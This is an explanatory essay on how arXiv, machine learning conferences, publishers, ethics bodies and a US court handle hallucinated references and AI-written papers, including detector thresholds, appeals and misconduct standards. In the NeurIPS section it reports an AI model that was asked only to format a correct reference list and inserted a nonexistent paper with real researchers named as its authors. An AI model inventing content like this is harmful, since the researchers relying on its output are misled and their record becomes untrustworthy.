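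The authors receive a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Tay points out that Dietterich described this penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal policy page, though he also explained it to *Nature*.

arXiv gives no warning before a ban, but heise online reports that a moderator must document the violation and that arXiv must confirm it internally. The Next Web adds that the confirmation comes from a section chair and that authors can appeal.

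By July, arXiv's description of the penalty seemed somewhat milder. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Only some of them will then have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. He described the threshold for the penalty as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation".

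Dietterich's examples aren't equally good evidence. A chatbot's leftover remark shows that a model was involved and that nobody read the passage carefully. A non-existent reference shows that nobody checked it, but it isn't incontrovertible evidence that a language model was involved, because people cited non-existent works before these models were available. Someone who copied an old phantom reference by hand could receive a penalty meant for unchecked AI output.

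As The Next Web argues, the rule spares arXiv from having to detect AI writing in a paper's text, but as worded it still requires arXiv to attribute the reference to a model. arXiv could avoid this by relying on its existing policy, which makes authors fully responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents are generated".

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so a mistaken decision can affect people who never worked on the reference list. It exempts people whom someone listed as co-authors without their consent. If a collaboration has thousands of members, arXiv would not suspend them all but would leave the main sanction to the collaboration, although it might also suspend the person who submitted the paper.

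arXiv may also have too many cases to handle. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson notes that thousands of affected papers a year would require individual decisions and replies to appeals. If arXiv pursued only a few, the risk of punishment might be too low to change authors' behaviour. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomes the ban because she thinks it mainly targets them and because legitimate authors can appeal.

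### Punishing AI writing itself

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, for papers that argue for a point of view, instead required people to write most of each paper. Authors could use AI for copy-editing and similar minor changes. A paper could therefore break the rule even if all its references were correct.

NeurIPS (2026) enforced this with Pangram, the commercial detector mentioned earlier. Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classes as AI-generated. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 papers scored 100%. The chairs worried that a little AI text could cause Pangram to flag a long passage, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. They then combined the scores with other evidence.

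| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or an author had another rejected submission | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Authors asked for proof |

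An author who used no AI and truthfully said so could be rejected under the third row with a score of 50%, while one who declared some use could score nearly 80% without penalty. The chairs presumably treated a high score after a denial as a sign of dishonesty, but that makes sense only if the score is accurate. Authors in the first three rows normally couldn't appeal.

The chairs cite audits that found a false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one wrongly flagged paper among 969. They also tested 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. By the rule of three, a sample that small can't exclude a false positive rate of nearly 2%, or about 18 papers among 969. The test also used the longer passages, so it doesn't directly measure the final method's errors.

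Authors could appeal for the 123 papers in the last row, but they had to provide a version history with a draft from before they used AI, one from just after the main AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI hadn't added new substance and that people had checked its work. The chairs say the burden of proof should fall on authors who make extensive use of AI. But an author who used no AI may have no suitable history to show.

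Unlike ICLR, NeurIPS does not require authors to disclose that they used a chatbot to tidy their grammar. It asks main-track authors to describe AI tools only when the tools are an important, original or non-standard part of the research method, and it exempts help with editing. The same exemption applies to papers on datasets and evaluations, but NeurIPS still makes those authors responsible for verifying their citations.

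Conferences can also reject papers that contain no error because someone broke a rule on AI use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML, another machine learning conference, rejected 497 papers because 398 people linked to them had broken its rules on using AI when reviewing other people's work.

### Correct the paper or retract it?

NeurIPS was more lenient about the papers on GPTZero's list, which it had already accepted for its 2025 conference. Its board said that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

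In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica accepts that such accidents happen. A friend of hers gave a model a complete and correct reference list and asked for minor formatting changes. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend and several famous researchers as its authors.

Jessica still rejects the board's reasoning. A reference is supposed to support a claim, so in her view a conference should treat an invented one as seriously as an invented experimental result. This comparison is too strong for many references, since an invented citation in the introduction doesn't make a mathematical proof wrong. But she also argues that leniency encourages authors to keep taking chances with unchecked output, and that objection applies even when the paper's results are sound. Her main concern is future policy, and she doesn't think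 it matters much whether the 2025 papers are corrected or retracted.

According to Fortune (2026), even one fabricated citation is in principle grounds for rejection under long-standing academic norms. Not all publishers follow this norm. Spokespeople for Sage and Taylor & Francis told Naddaf and Quill that the publishers may reject a submission, or ask for a revision if the false references don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor problems. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references.

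Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Taylor & Francis journal *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of false references, and doesn't let the authors resubmit.

Once a paper is published, Springer Nature considers how the error arose. To get a correction, the authors must document the cause and show that readers can rely on the rest of the paper. The second condition matters because a chat log might show how a false reference arose but nothing about the data. The publisher's Chris Graf says that these references more often reflect broader problems with a paper.

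Tay gives two examples of Springer Nature retractions in which the problems were much too widespread for a simple correction. One was a book on machine learning, for which the publisher couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references. The other was an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly didn't exist.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, and correction when only a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is misleading. It holds authors fully responsible for everything in their manuscript, including any parts that an AI tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong. Both ask authors to disclose their use of AI. An editor can therefore hold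 an author responsible for a false reference without proving that a model produced it, but to enforce the disclosure rule, the editor needs to know whether the author used AI.

Some researchers want journals to act even when the errors don't affect a paper's findings. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must publish a correction even if the authors had properly disclosed their AI use. Guillaume Cabanac, whose preprint was the subject of a false reference, thinks publishers should promptly issue an expression of concern (a public warning about a paper) and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

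### When is a false reference research misconduct?

The US Public Health Service's rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and fabrication as making up data or results. In most papers, references are neither data nor results. A chemist who cites a non-existent article in an introduction has made a false statement about the literature but hasn't invented a measurement.

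According to Naddaf and Quill's summary, David Resnik and Hosseini argue that references serve as data in literature reviews and in bibliometric studies, which analyse publications statistically. If a review concludes that a treatment works in 15 of 20 trials, and three of those trials don't exist, the false references directly affect the result. Resnik and Hosseini would classify such references as fabricated data.

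This is a sensible distinction because it depends on the reference's role in the paper. It would exclude the chemist's introduction, but also an invented source that supports an important argument in an essay, which some readers would consider equally serious.

Under the US rules, a finding of misconduct requires more than fabricated data. The researcher must also have departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error doesn't count as misconduct. The institution must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.

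The version of the rules that institutions have had to follow since January 2026 defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk. An author who pastes 20 trials from a chatbot into a review without looking at any of them could well be reckless, since the risk of false references is now widely known. Jessica argues that machine learning researchers can rarely claim they didn't know what errors these models make. An author who read all 20 trials and then asked a model to format the list has a much better case for honest error.

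The origin of the reference therefore matters mainly as evidence of what the author knew. An author who made up a reference knew it was false, while one who got it from a chatbot may have been reckless or merely careless.

### Invented books in a school project

In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high school student challenged his punishment for using AI in a history project. He and a classmate had submitted a script about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Its first footnote cited a book that doesn't exist, *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball* by "Robert Lee". The third cited another apparently invented book, by "Jane Doe".

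The school had evidence beyond the footnotes. The plagiarism-checking service Turnitin flagged parts of the script as AI-generated, so the teacher examined the document's revision history. It showed large blocks of pasted text and about 52 minutes of work by the student, compared with seven to nine hours for others in the class. Two other programs also suggested AI use.

A student's family accepted that he had used AI, but argued that the school's handbook didn't forbid it. A federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade or clear his record while the case continued. The judge concluded that the student and his partner had copied AI text indiscriminately, apparently without reviewing the sources that came with it.

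The false books helped show that carelessness, since a student who had looked for them would have found nothing. They mattered less for showing that the student had used AI, because the family had admitted it and the revision history was separate evidence of pasting. The case therefore doesn't show that a school could rely on false references alone if a student denied using AI.

Universities face that question when a student says they copied or made up the source themselves. In England and Wales, good-practice guidance from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints, says the university should normally have to prove its case. Most panels use the balance of probabilities, so an allegation succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true.

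A false reference alone may or may not meet that standard. In the collections of papers discussed earlier, roughly 45% to 90% of recent cases were above the old rate, a range that includes 50%. Those figures are for researchers, and the share among students could be higher or lower. Many students use chatbots, but a substantial minority in the 1999 survey also admitted to fabricating or falsifying bibliographies. Drafts and a conversation about the sources could help a panel decide. If the charge is only that the student submitted an invented source, the panel doesn't need to determine where it came from.

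### What a wrong inference costs

Two hypothetical authors each submit a paper with one non-existent reference. The first author's reference list was correct until an AI model added the false entry while formatting it. The second author used no AI and copied the entry from an older paper. The table shows how the rules, as written, would apply to each author.

| Rule | A model added the reference while formatting | The author copied it without using AI |
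|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | Rejection | Rejection |
| ICLR 2026 | Rejection | Rejection |
| arXiv 2026 | One-year ban | No ban, if arXiv accepts the explanation |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers, rule on AI writing | No violation | No violation |
| Springer Nature, after publication | Correction, if the authors can document the cause and the rest is reliable | The same |

ACL and ICLR apply the same rules whether or not AI caused the error, so a wrong guess about AI can't change the result. If checkers mistake a real work for a non-existent one, the author may lose a publication, but can often prove the mistake by producing the work. ICLR also rejects papers for "egregiously incorrect" details, so someone must judge how serious an error is. A badly wrong title from a database's cite button might count, even though the author's only mistake was to trust the database.

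Under arXiv's rule, the second author could lose access to the server for a year because of a wrong guess about the cause. A conference that used the same reasoning could wrongly accuse many authors. If AI caused the false references in 45% to 90% of the 647 rejected ICLR submissions, the other 65 to 356 had them for reasons that predate AI. ICLR would then be wrong to accuse every author of taking a false reference from a model, even though all 647 papers contained one. The percentages come from other collections, so this is only a rough illustration.

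Proving that one didn't use AI is also much harder than proving that a work exists. The second author could point to the older paper containing the entry, if they remembered which one. An author whose writing a detector has wrongly flagged as AI-generated may have no similar evidence.

However, a rule against false references misses most AI use. Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools for academic searches, through a checking program. The program flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works. An author could take every source from such a tool without reading any of them, and a conference that checked only whether the works exist would find nothing wrong.
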